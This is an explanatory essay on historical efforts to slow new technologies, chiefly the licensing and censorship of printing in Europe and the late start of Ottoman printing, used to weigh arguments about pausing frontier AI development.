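# Historical precedents for slowing technologies, from the printing press and electricity to calls for an AI pause

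## What it means to slow a technology

Rulers, churches, legislatures, rival firms, workers and scientists have tried to slow new technologies for centuries, from the printing press to artificial intelligence (AI). Some wanted to stop a technology completely, while others wanted only to delay it, require a licence for it or change who owned it. This history is now part of the dispute over AI, in which campaigners and some researchers have called since 2023 for a pause in developing the most capable models. Opponents sometimes answer that pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back progress almost everywhere because so many later technologies came to depend on electricity.

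Judging that comparison requires knowing whether AI and electricity are the same kind of technology, what exactly would have stopped in 1880, and what effect earlier attempts to slow technologies had. The evidence on those earlier attempts is easy to misread.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in a 1995 paper, from which economists usually draw three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy; it keeps improving, which keeps lowering costs for its users; and it makes it easier to invent new products and processes in the sectors that adopt it. The argument against pausing relies mostly on the third criterion, because it explains how halting one technology could hold back others.

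Steam meets the criteria. Engines pumped water out of Cornish tin mines before they powered trains (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023, *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*). The wider economy benefited only after 1830, according to work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (summarised in Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on the whole, and owners had to bring workers into factories before they could get the full benefit of the engines.

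Hardly anyone disputes that electricity is a general purpose technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2018), in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, describe how it changed the layout of factories. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one central shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand nearest to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped make Ford's assembly line possible.

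For AI the evidence is recent but points the same way. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, test generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, against the three criteria. Surveys of its spread differ widely. The US Census Bureau found about 17 percent of firms using some form of AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 percent in November 2025, probably mostly because its sample includes many large corporations. Improvement is easier to measure. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor, the type of chip that AI models run on, performed 0.3 trillion operations a second, and in 2024 a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion. Baily and colleagues cite coding agents and software that builds AI into robots as examples of further inventions. They still regard the size and timing of the economic gains as uncertain,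 partly because ordinary firms may not reorganise themselves enough to benefit and because the surge in productivity from computing arrived some fifty years after the basic inventions. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, reach a similar view for the OECD, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) states without qualification that AI meets all three criteria.

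Printing has a weaker claim to be on the list because the press had one use, reproducing text and images, even though nearly every trade came to rely on the results. Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions of a general-purpose technology. The narrow one requires that it "has many uses across most of the economy", which excludes printing. The broad one, which they prefer, requires only that it be "widely used", and so includes printing along with the railway and the three-masted sailing ship. Other scholars count only two or three technologies since the industrial revolution, and the economic historian Alexander Field doubts that even steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to share a label. For the argument about pausing, the label matters less than whether restrictions on the press held back other inventions. It is at least plausible that they did, since Baily and colleagues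 mention the printing press and the word processor together as catalysts for invention.

However, knowing that a technology is general-purpose does not establish how much a country would lose by delaying it. Lasers meet all of Bekar and colleagues' criteria but caused no great upheaval, because they fitted into the existing economy. Even electricity brought uneven gains. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares its use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century, and finds no general boost to productivity. A country that had waited five years for electric motors might have lost a great deal or rather little.

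### Where a restriction can act

Another difficulty with "pausing electricity in 1880" is that electricity was not one thing. Bekar and colleagues describe it as an evolving bundle of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current, with no single critical invention and no clear date of arrival. By 1880 telegraph companies had used electricity for decades, and the practical dynamo, a machine that turns motion into current, was 13 years old. Somebody who wanted to halt electricity that year could have stopped research on generators, banned the construction of power stations, refused companies permission to lay cables under the streets, or kept electric lamps out of homes, and each of these would have had different effects.

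Technological change can be divided into five stages. Invention produces a new method, and improvement makes it better or cheaper. Investment pays for infrastructure, such as power stations for electricity and data centres for AI. Deployment makes a working product available to users, and diffusion is the spread of an existing technology among them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction between new AI methods, the products that firms build from them, and adoption and diffusion. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, and for that reason they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as an example of a product,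 and people who build simple apps with AI as an example of early adopters.

Proposals to slow AI fall at different points along this line. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of capping the capability of the AI that companies may use to automate their own research, which would act on improvement. A moratorium on data centres acts on investment, and a tax on each unit of text that a model processes acts on deployment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) criticises the last two as poorly targeted. If the danger lies in the most capable models, a flat tax on use does little to reduce it, and a data-centre moratorium also restricts useful, specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

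The best-known pause proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of training their successors. They would leave existing models in use. The nearest equivalent in 1880 would have been a freeze on developing better generators and lamps, with everyone still free to install existing types. Because those machines were so crude, people could have lost a great deal from such a freeze, but it would still have been different from a ban on electric light.

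### The forms that slowing takes

*Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which the participants all considered AI dangerous but could not agree on what they meant by "pause". Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing down" for three different things: slower progress overall, as when funding falls; a shift of effort from risky work to other work; and a halt to some category of work until there is strong reason to think it safe.

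The main ways to slow a technology are older than AI. The table lists them roughly from most to least direct, and the examples from genetics and vaccines come from Grace.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause (moratorium) | Halts a defined activity until a date or until someone meets a condition | Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium and then adopted guidelines |
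| Ban | Prohibits an activity with no planned end | The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s |
| Prior licensing | Requires official permission before a work or product comes out | Covid vaccines had to pass through trials before the public could have them |
| Tax or ownership rule | Leaves the activity legal but makes it dearer or less profitable | A British law of 1882 let local authorities buy out electric lighting companies after 21 years |
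| Liability | Makes producers pay for harm after the event | Cessna stopped building small piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits |
| Refusal of funds | Withholds money without prohibiting the work | In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed |

Actors can also show restraint without any rule, by deciding not to develop or use a technology they had reason to want. Grace suggests that many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, even though they had no explicit agreement and the work might have made them more competitive.

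*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* compares hard caps with taxes. A cap fixes the amount of the activity but leaves the cost to industry uncertain, while a tax makes the cost predictable but leaves the amount uncertain. A cap therefore suits a harm that arrives suddenly past some threshold, and a tax suits one that grows smoothly. The essay also treats pausing and slowing as differing only in degree, which seems right, since a pause with enough exemptions only slows the activity and a licensing requirement amounts to a ban if officials never grant a licence.

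### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to a sixteenth-century censor's licence and to a limit on computing power today.

1. Did the measure bind? It bound if people acted differently because of it. A cap on the size of AI training runs changes nothing while every company's plans stay below the cap, and a law that nobody enforces may never change anything.

2. How long did it last? The time on the statute book and the delay to the technology can differ. During a six-month pause on large training runs, chips and algorithms would go on improving, so developers could make up part of the lost ground quickly once the pause ended. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls this stored-up progress an overhang. On that account a six-month pause buys less than six months.

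3. Did the activity leak elsewhere? Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to people, places or methods that the restriction does not reach. After the federal government limited its money for stem-cell research, California's voters approved $3 billion of state money in 2004. An overhang makes leakage worse, since each year of progress in chips and algorithms brings the forbidden capability within reach of more people.

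4. Did it achieve its stated purpose? The test is the aim of those who imposed the measure, whether or not later generations share it. A moratorium that lasts a year and yields workable safety rules has succeeded. A censorship law can close printing shops for decades and still fail to keep a single heresy out of the country.

5. What did it cost against the counterfactual? The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure. It is the hardest thing to establish, and Cave and colleagues warn that for technologies with such broad effects a suitable baseline is commonly missing.

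The strep A case shows how much depends on that baseline. Grace notes that the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide while the ban on trials was in place. The harm done by the ban depends on whether the trials would have produced a vaccine that worked, how soon, and how many of the people at risk would have received it, so it can't be calculated by multiplying the annual deaths by the length of the ban. It could be enormous or close to zero. Substitutes also matter, because money and talent go elsewhere when one industry slows. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes this point against those who expect disaster from a halt to AI, and describes an earlier case in which other industries kept growth and innovation going.

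### Slow adoption and its causes

The most common mistake is to assume that a law slowed a technology's adoption because adoption was slow after the law passed. Cave and colleagues caution that the order of historical events does not show that one caused another.

Suppose that a country taxes a new electric pump in 1900, and by 1910 only 4 percent of its farms own one. In a neighbouring country with similar farms and incomes but no tax, 5 percent do. In both countries the pump costs more than most farmers earn in a year, and few farms have a power line. Using the neighbour as a rough counterfactual, we can estimate that the tax lowered ownership by about one percentage point. Nearly all the farms without a pump would have gone without it anyway. A historian who looked only at the first country, where farmers were complaining about the tax in every newspaper, could easily conclude that the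 tax had kept the pump off the farms.

If 30 percent of the neighbour's farms had the pump, the tax could well explain the difference, though the historian would still have to rule out cheaper credit or an earlier power network across the border. The comparison can also understate the harm a tax does. If the taxing country was the pump's main market, the lost sales may have left manufacturers with little reason to improve it. The tax would then have held back farmers in both countries, and the small gap between them would leave out most of the damage. This is a particular worry with general-purpose technologies, whose benefits come largely from later improvements and from other people's inventions.

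Technologies have often spread slowly without any law restricting them. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* explains that steam was slow to reach American farms, even as it transformed heavy industry, because early ploughing and threshing machines weighed over 30,000 pounds, broke down easily and cost far more than a small farmer could pay. Penicillin was also delayed. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year by Grace's figures, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. If a government had restricted research on moulds in 1929, historians would probably blame the restriction for the whole delay.

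## Licensing and censorship of the printing press in Europe

In 1473 or 1474 Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar who copied manuscripts on the Venetian island of Murano, asked the Doge, Venice's head of state, to shut down the city's printing presses. His main grievance in the appeal, which is reproduced in English in History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing*, was that printers sold books so cheaply that "a true writer dies of hunger", by which he meant a scribe. He added that girls were learning to sin from printed copies of Ovid. Delloso (2015), in *Litre de stampa son caliginose*, finds that his manuscripts also express worries that printers would introduce errors into sacred texts and that pupils who no longer copied books by hand would learn less from them.

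The Doge did nothing. Venetian printers had issued 176 editions in the previous five years, and by 1500 they had issued more than 4,000, or 13 to 14 percent of all books published in Europe, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*. De Strata was partly right, since many early editions of the classics were full of mistakes, and one especially bad edition of Ovid drove a better one off the market.

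In 1469, while trying to attract printers, the Venetian government gave a German, Johannes of Speyer, the sole right to print in Venice and its territories for five years. He died within months, which ended the monopoly. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's Venetian monopoly (1469)*, argues that Venice would never have become Europe's fastest-growing publishing centre if the grant had run its full term. The state then left the trade almost alone until 1515.

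A better-known story holds that the scribes of Paris did delay printing, by 20 years. The economic historian Joel Mokyr repeats it in a passage quoted by the blog wiser today (2011), and *Industrial Conditions of the Past and their Relation to the Printer's Problem* counts the 20 years from the invention of printing. The claim is weak because it treats the whole interval between Johannes Gutenberg's press in Mainz, set up around 1450, and the first press in Paris, in 1470, as a delay. The same method would give London a delay of 27 years. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, dates the first press outside the German-speaking lands to 1465, and the Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017) dates Rome's to 1467, Venice's to 1469 and Nuremberg's to 1470.

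Another, simpler explanation for the gap is that for some years only a few men from Mainz knew how to cast metal type, and the French king sent someone there in 1458 to learn how, according to History of the Germans' *How Printing Changed the World*. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) cites several historians who found that guilds and governments did not regulate the early trade, and notes that two Sorbonne professors brought the first press to Paris. The scribes may well have fought the printers, but given the dates, they could have caused a delay of five years at most, and probably less.

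### The English licensing system

Most governments wanted printing presses but also wanted to control what was printed. England left much of the enforcement to the printing trade itself.

In 1557 Mary I and her husband Philip granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. From then on only its members and holders of a royal patent could print in England. The Company's officers could search the premises of any printer, binder or bookseller, seize illegal books and jail people who printed without the right to do so. They also had a commercial reason to use these powers, because a member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it, and a search for heretical books could also uncover pirated copies of members' titles.

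The charter settled who could print, but each text also needed permission. In 1559 Elizabeth I required new books to have her approval or that of her councillors or senior churchmen, though officials enforced this unevenly. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges that sat without a jury, tightened the rules. Its decree confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, and made printers register their presses with the Company. It barred new printing houses until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought the number had fallen far enough. They or their deputies also had to approve almost every text before it was printed.

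A further decree in 1637 allowed only four type-founders, who cast the metal letters, and 20 master printers, not counting the royal and university printers. It assigned the licensing of law books to senior judges, of history and politics to the secretaries of state, and of nearly everything else to the churchmen or the universities. Printers had to submit two copies of each text so that the licenser could keep one and compare it with the printed book. Anyone who printed without belonging to the authorised trade risked the pillory and a whipping.

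Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, during its quarrel with Charles I, and the licensing system lost the court that enforced it. The number of surviving titles rose from under a thousand in 1640 to about four thousand in 1642, most of them short pamphlets. The increase is fairly good evidence that the controls had limited printing, although a political crisis would have produced more pamphlets under any law. Parliament soon came to dislike free printing too, and restored licensing in 1643. In 1644 John Milton published an unlicensed pamphlet, *Areopagitica*, which is the most famous English attack on licensing.

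The Licensing Act of 1662 turned most of the 1637 decree into statute after the monarchy returned. It let the Company's officers, and messengers with a warrant from the king or a secretary of state, take a constable and search any house where they suspected unlicensed printing. Roger L'Estrange, a royalist journalist, became Surveyor of the Press in 1663. That October he raided John Twyn's workshop before dawn and found him printing a pamphlet that defended rebellion. The Crown executed Twyn for treason.

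Printers and authors had several ways round the system:

- They left the printer's name off the title page or invented a foreign one.
- They moved the press. The Puritans behind the Marprelate tracts, a series of satires on the bishops, carried theirs between country houses in 1588 and 1589 until the authorities caught up with it near Manchester.
- They printed abroad. Catholics and Puritans both used presses in the Low Countries and smuggled the books home, a clear case of leakage.
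- They went back to handwriting. Professional copyists sold political texts and newsletters that no rule on presses could reach.

L'Estrange also complained that the Company's officers were too lenient with their own members. Many harmless books came out without a licence because nobody bothered to prosecute. France tried to close some of these gaps by controlling printing equipment. *Industrial Conditions of the Past* describes a decree of 1670 that required the sale of any press or set of type for use in Paris to be declared to the authorities beforehand.

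The English law was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. It had expired once before, from 1679 to 1685, when a political crisis cut Parliament short. In 1695 the House of Commons left it off a list of laws to continue. The Lords put it back, the Commons sent them 18 objections, and the Lords gave way and the Act lapsed. The objections, which drew on a memorandum by the philosopher John Locke, were mostly practical: the Act gave the Stationers a monopoly, delayed imported books at the port, let officials search homes on suspicion and set no limit on licensers' fees. None was based on a general right to print without permission. Members of Parliament meant to pass a replacement, but several bills failed over the following years.

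After the Licensing Act lapsed in 1695, England controlled the press through liability and taxation instead of prior licensing. Authors and printers still faced prosecution for seditious libel after publication, and from 1712 Parliament taxed newspapers and pamphlets. Printers set up in Bristol and Shrewsbury within about a year of the lapse, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. This quick spread to the provinces suggests that the law had been keeping presses out of towns that could support them.

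### The Index of Prohibited Books

The Catholic Church's controls covered more of Europe and lasted far longer. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559, and the Council of Trent revised it in 1564. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) describes its three parts: the first condemned all past and future works by certain heretical authors, the second listed particular works by authors who remained in the Church, and the third dealt with anonymous books. The Inquisition enforced the Index, and readers who kept a forbidden book risked excommunication and the loss of their property. The Church published the last edition of the Index in 1948.

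The Index usually applied to books already published, and the Church had a milder measure than a ban for those it thought partly useful. Under the rules of 1564, such a book could circulate once a Catholic censor had expurgated it by removing or rewriting the offending passages. The Congregation of the Index, a committee of cardinals that the pope set up in 1571, and theologians working for local inquisitors drew up the corrections. Printers followed them in new editions, while owners and inquisitors corrected old copies by inking out lines, pasting slips over them or cutting out pages. The work was slow, and Rome published only one volume of corrections, in 1607, covering about 50 authors. A book that the Index suspended "until corrected" could therefore stay out of reach for decades.

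Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth shows the limited reach of Church censorship. He published it in 1543 with the encouragement of senior clerics, and the Church suspended it only in 1616. In 1620 the Congregation of the Index issued about ten changes, most of which turned statements about the Earth's motion into hypotheses. When the astronomer Owen Gingerich examined the surviving copies, he found corrections in more than half of those that had been in Italy but in hardly any from elsewhere, even from other Catholic countries.

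Church leaders did not oppose the printing press itself. Sachet's *Publishing for the Popes* traces sixty years of papal attempts to establish a press in Rome, which ended with the founding of the Vatican's own printing house in 1587.

### What censorship cost Italian scholarship

Blasutto and de la Croix try to measure the damage. They collected the names of scholars who held posts at Italian universities or belonged to Italian academies between 1400 and 1750, counted the editions of each scholar's works in modern library catalogues, and checked who appeared on the Index. Italy's decline is plain in the median number of publications per published scholar:

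| Period | Italy | Great Britain and Ireland | All Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 15 | 27 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 | 53 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 | 61 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 210 | 59 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 | 51 |

The Church censored only 11 percent of the scholars of 1470–1539, many of them after their deaths, and 5 percent of those of 1680–1749, but they included the most successful. The median censored author had about 13 times as many publications as the median scholar in the earlier group, and about six times as many in the later one. Blasutto and de la Croix infer that able people had learned to choose safe subjects. Their examples include Michelangelo Ricci, a Roman who gave up mathematics and became an authority on canon law. They acknowledge that a change in the Church's policy could produce the same pattern.

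To get from this pattern to a cost they need a counterfactual, and they build one with a model. Each generation of scholars reads some of the books that the last one left, learns from the best of them and writes new ones. Books are either compliant or "revolutionary", meaning contrary to Church doctrine, and printers choose between the two kinds by quality and price. Censorship removes a fraction β of the revolutionary books, so the next generation has less to learn from on that side and more printers turn to compliant work. If m is the share of printers producing revolutionary books in one 70-year period, the share in the next is

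(1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²].

Because the formula squares the shares, a share above 50 percent keeps growing without censorship, and a share below it keeps shrinking. Censorship at the estimated rate of 18 percent raises that threshold to about 55 percent. Starting from the estimated share of 52 percent just before censorship began, the formula gives 54 percent in the next period without censorship and 49 percent with it. By 1680–1749, the model gives 62 percent without censorship and 29 percent with it.

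The study measures output by the natural logarithm of a scholar's publications. In its model, the average for 1680–1749 is 4.2 with censorship and 6.0 without it. The 43 percent usually quoted is the increase from 4.2 to 6.0, not the increase in publications, which is roughly sixfold for a typical scholar. About half the loss comes from talent shifting into compliant work and half from scholars having fewer books to learn from, although the two effects overlap and the split depends on how one divides the overlap.

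The size of the figure depends heavily on the model. In the model, Italy started so near the tipping point that a modest rate of censorship could reverse its direction. Both the tipping point and the share of revolutionary authors were estimated by fitting the model to the data, not observed directly. Variations on the method give a range of 27 to 59 percent. Some results support the model. It reproduces the gap in output between censored and uncensored authors, which Blasutto and de la Croix did not use to fit it, and Italy's falling incomes explain only about a quarter as much of the decline as censorship does.

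Britain is a less clear test. With British censorship set to zero, the model tracks the rise of British scholarship fairly well, but English authors worked under licensing for most of that rise, and the highest median in the table falls in 1610–1679. Blasutto and de la Croix say that other states generally enforced their rules less strictly than Rome did. English licensers also cared more about religion and politics than about natural philosophy, and from 1662 the Royal Society, England's new scientific academy, could authorise its own publications. The British case therefore fits the narrower claim that censorship harms scholarship most when it reaches scholarly ideas, but gives little support to the idea that any licensing system would have had Italy's results.

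### What the press was worth to a city

Dittmar studied what cities gained from having a printing press. Printers had set up in 205 European cities by 1500, and he reports that these cities grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar ones. His estimates vary widely. A regression that controls for ports, rivers, universities, capitals and other advantages gives about 20 percentage points of extra growth over the century, while his preferred test of whether printing caused the growth gives 78.

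Printers may have picked towns that were about to boom anyway, so Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an instrument, a factor that affects whether a city got a press but does not otherwise affect its growth. Casting type was a trade secret that men from Mainz carried outwards, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner. If distance matters only for that reason, any extra growth near Mainz must come from printing, and dividing the effect of distance on growth by its effect on adoption gives the effect of a press. With rounded figures, this is −0.03 divided by −0.06, or about 0.5. The exact estimate is 0.58 in logarithms, or 78 percent.

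In the instrument's favour, cities near Mainz were not significantly larger in 1500 or more likely to have had a university in 1450, and distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg does not produce a significant result. But its central assumption cannot be proved, because Mainz lies on the Rhine, a major trade route, and its neighbours may have had other advantages after 1500. The comparison with the century before printing also cannot rule out a head start for cities near Mainz. Growth fell with distance from Mainz in 1400–1500 too, by an estimated 0.05 compared with 0.03 afterwards, though the earlier estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could easily be zero.

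The benefit of an early press to city growth appears almost entirely in ports, where cheap water transport let merchants profit from printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. Only 16 of the port cities in that comparison had early presses. Inland, the effect is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Early modern cities also grew mainly by attracting migrants, so a city with a press may have drawn some of its people from other cities, although Dittmar presents evidence against this. Economists have found no effect of printing on productivity across whole economies.

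Even on a cautious reading, early presses brought a sizeable benefit to some trading cities. This suggests that the English rule that kept printers out of Bristol, a busy port, until 1695 held back the city's economy, though Dittmar does not test the effect of presses that arrived so late.

### Religious war and witch trials

The advantage did not last in Germany, where cities with early presses grew more slowly than those without over 1500–1800, largely because the Thirty Years War (1618–1648) depopulated many of them. Parts of north-eastern Germany lost up to 30 percent of their people. Dittmar does not treat the war as unrelated to printing. He cites historians who argue that the Protestant Reformation could not have spread without the press, which made Martin Luther the first best-selling author, and the war was partly a conflict between Catholics and Protestants. Printing was only one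 of several causes, as princes also fought over territory and power, but an account of printing's benefits is incomplete if it leaves out the religious wars.

Control did little to prevent this in Germany. The Edict of Worms banned Luther's writings in 1521, but the empire consisted of hundreds of territories, and printers kept working wherever the local ruler or city council sympathised with him. In Italy and Spain, where enforcement was stronger, Protestantism never took hold and neither country had a religious civil war like those in France and Germany. Censorship probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Inquisition's arrests of Protestants. England's history suggests that censorship mattered less. Its civil war broke out a year after licensing collapsed, but the quarrel over taxes, religion and royal power was already under way, and no war on that scale followed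 when licensing finally lapsed in 1695.

Historians also connect printing with the witch trials, in which European courts executed about 40,000 to 60,000 people. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for finding and prosecuting witches by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, first appeared in 1486 and had more than a dozen editions by 1520. Printing could spread its theory of a satanic conspiracy to judges who would never have seen a manuscript. The timing fits only loosely, because the worst trials came between about 1560 and 1650, decades after these editions. Weak supervision of local courts, failed harvests and religious rivalry also contributed to the trials.

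Censorship was badly suited to preventing this harm because many of the authorities believed in the conspiracy. Kramer printed his manual with a papal bull at the front. When the Catholic theologian Cornelius Loos tried to publish an attack on the trials in Cologne in 1592, officials seized the text, imprisoned him and made him recant. The Jesuit Friedrich Spee published his own criticism anonymously in 1631, without his order's permission. Italy and Spain controlled books strictly and executed comparatively few witches, but the low numbers are more likely due to their inquisitors, who demanded better evidence than German local courts did.

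## Rulers' interests and the late start of Ottoman printing

Most European rulers allowed printing under license. The Ottoman Empire is the usual example of a state that kept the press out. In November 2023 Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the Middle East had banned printing for 200 years, and he offered this as a warning against overregulating AI. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports his account, in which calligraphers asked Sultan Selim I to protect their jobs, religious scholars warned of false Qur'ans, and the sultan's advisers proposed banning the press and watching how it affected other societies.

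Ottoman Turkish, the language of government, was written in Arabic letters, and no press printed books in it until the 1720s, more than 270 years after Gutenberg. This late start is well documented, but the evidence for a ban, and for the reasons behind it, is much weaker.

### Presses in the empire before 1727

The empire's non-Muslim subjects had been printing since the fifteenth century. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) dates the first press in Istanbul to 1493, when the brothers David and Samuel ben Nahmias, Jewish refugees from the Iberian peninsula, brought their equipment with them. Hebrew presses followed in Salonica, Cairo, Damascus and other cities. Abgar of Tokat, an Armenian who had learned the craft in Venice, opened a press in Istanbul in 1567, and the monk Nicodemus Metaxas opened a Greek press there in 1627. Sabev has found no document that required non-Muslims to get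 the sultan's permission to print for their own communities.

Officials sometimes closed a press, usually because one Christian group had complained about another. In January 1628 the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, destroyed Metaxas's press after Jesuits backed by the French embassy persuaded the court that he was printing material against Islam. In 1701 the authorities closed an Armenian press that printed Catholic texts, but they left the other Armenian presses alone.

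Some Arabic-script texts had already been printed in the Ottoman Empire. Christians in Aleppo printed religious books in Arabic type between 1706 and 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed poll-tax receipts from the 1690s, made either for the government or as forgeries.

The first press for Turkish readers was a private venture. İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, founded it with Mehmed Said Efendi, who had visited Paris with his father's embassy in 1720–21. In 1726 Müteferrika wrote a treatise on the benefits of printing, which sixteen senior religious officials praised. The empire's chief jurist ruled that printing was lawful if educated men checked the proofs, and in 1727 Sultan Ahmed III gave his permission. His decree covered dictionaries and books on history, medicine, astronomy, geography and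 logic, but excluded religious law, commentary on the Qur'an, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. The first book, a dictionary, came out in 1729.

### The story of the sultans' bans

The claim that sultans had banned printing seems to begin with André Thevet, a French priest who had travelled in the empire in 1549. He wrote in the Gutenberg chapter of his 1584 collection of biographies that Bayezid II had forbidden the Turks in 1483 to use printed books, on pain of death, and that Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the claim from early modern Europe to nineteenth-century Ottomans, who adopted it, and twentieth-century historians, who made it standard. She argues that the surviving sources do not support it.

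The details have changed in retelling. Many accounts now date the first edict to 1485, and in the version historians often quote, the crime is printing books rather than using printed ones. Thevet's passage does not mention calligraphers or cautious advisers.

No one has found either edict. *The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) reports that a Turkish journal mentioned the first edict in 1911, and that a scholar replied there in 1916 that the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553. The archives therefore offer little evidence either way, since a real edict of 1483 would probably be missing too. Much then depends on whether Thevet is reliable. In the same passage, he states that Armenians produced their books only by hand, but Abgar had been printing Armenian books in Istanbul less than twenty years earlier.

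The surviving documents are more favorable to print. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who imported printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, after people had broken into their shipments. That order is hard to reconcile with a standing death penalty for using printed books, although it leaves open whether anyone could print them inside the empire. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, adds that a sultan's decree lasted only for his reign, so Selim's would have lapsed in 1520 unless a successor renewed it.

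European visitors disagreed about whether the Ottomans forbade printing. Paul Rycaut, an Englishman, wrote in 1668 that they did. Giovanni Battista Donado, the Venetian envoy in Istanbul, denied it in 1688. So did Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian officer who knew Turkish, had lived among the Ottomans as a prisoner of war and later ran his own press.

Two sixteenth-century French travellers, Pierre Belon and Nicolas de Nicolay, reported that Jewish printers could not print in Arabic or Turkish. In 1634 the book collector Jacob Roman planned to print a work in Hebrew, Latin and Arabic in Istanbul, and wrote that he would have to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want Arabic type used. The historian John-Paul Ghobrial has suggested that the story of a general ban grew out of a restriction like this on non-Muslim printers. This seems the most likely explanation,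 but it leaves unclear whether Muslims faced any restriction.

Others go further. Pearse concludes that "there was plainly a ban in practical effect", and Coşgel and colleagues read the decree of 1727, which said printing would one day be "unveiled like a bride", as lifting a major restriction. But the decree praises printing at length without mentioning an earlier prohibition. The absence of Muslim presses does not prove there was a ban either, because there would also have been none if no Muslim had wanted to open one.

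Schwartz also objects to asking what took the Ottomans so long. She argues that the question treats Europe's experience as the normal path and assumes that print would transform any society it reached. European writers had already judged the Ottomans inadequate, and a ban gave them an explanation. Her point is a good reason not to count the whole period from 1450 to 1727 as a delay, but the question is still worth asking because some Ottomans themselves felt the lack of printing. The geographer Kātib Çelebi complained in the seventeenth century that without it, illustrating even a single page was difficult, and the decree of 1727 presented the press as a remedy for the loss of old books and for careless copying.

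### Scribes, readers and manuscripts

Marsigli thought the Turks wanted to protect their copyists, of whom he counted 90,000 in Istanbul. The figure must be far too high, since the city had well under a million people, but several other travellers gave the same reason. Joseph von Petrasch, who wrote an account of Müteferrika's press in 1747, had heard that scribes and scholars defeated a plan for a press under Mehmed IV, who reigned from 1648 to 1687. The terms of 1727 fit this explanation well, because they left religious texts to the copyists.

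Scribes and scholars did not always oppose the press, though. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that religious scholars corrected the proofs of Müteferrika's books, that senior judges revived his press after he died in 1747, and that calligraphers helped shape the look of printed books in the nineteenth century. These examples show that a ruler could win over these professions by giving them a role, but they all date from after the sultan had given permission, so they can't show how the same professions would have reacted in 1500.

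Demand may have been weak as well. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome printed Arabic editions of Avicenna's medical textbook, a geography by al-Idrisi and a commentary on Euclid. About 80 years later the French scholar Antoine Galland saw the Avicenna in an Istanbul bookshop. The owner had long failed to sell it, though he asked much less for it than for a manuscript. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 unsold copies of the Avicenna, 1,129 of the al-Idrisi and 1,967 of the Euclid. These poor sales are an imperfect test of demand, since European printers of Arabic were notorious for their mistakes and readers might have trusted a local edition more. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2 or 3 percent even in 1800, which would also have limited sales, but scarce and expensive books may be one reason so few people could read.

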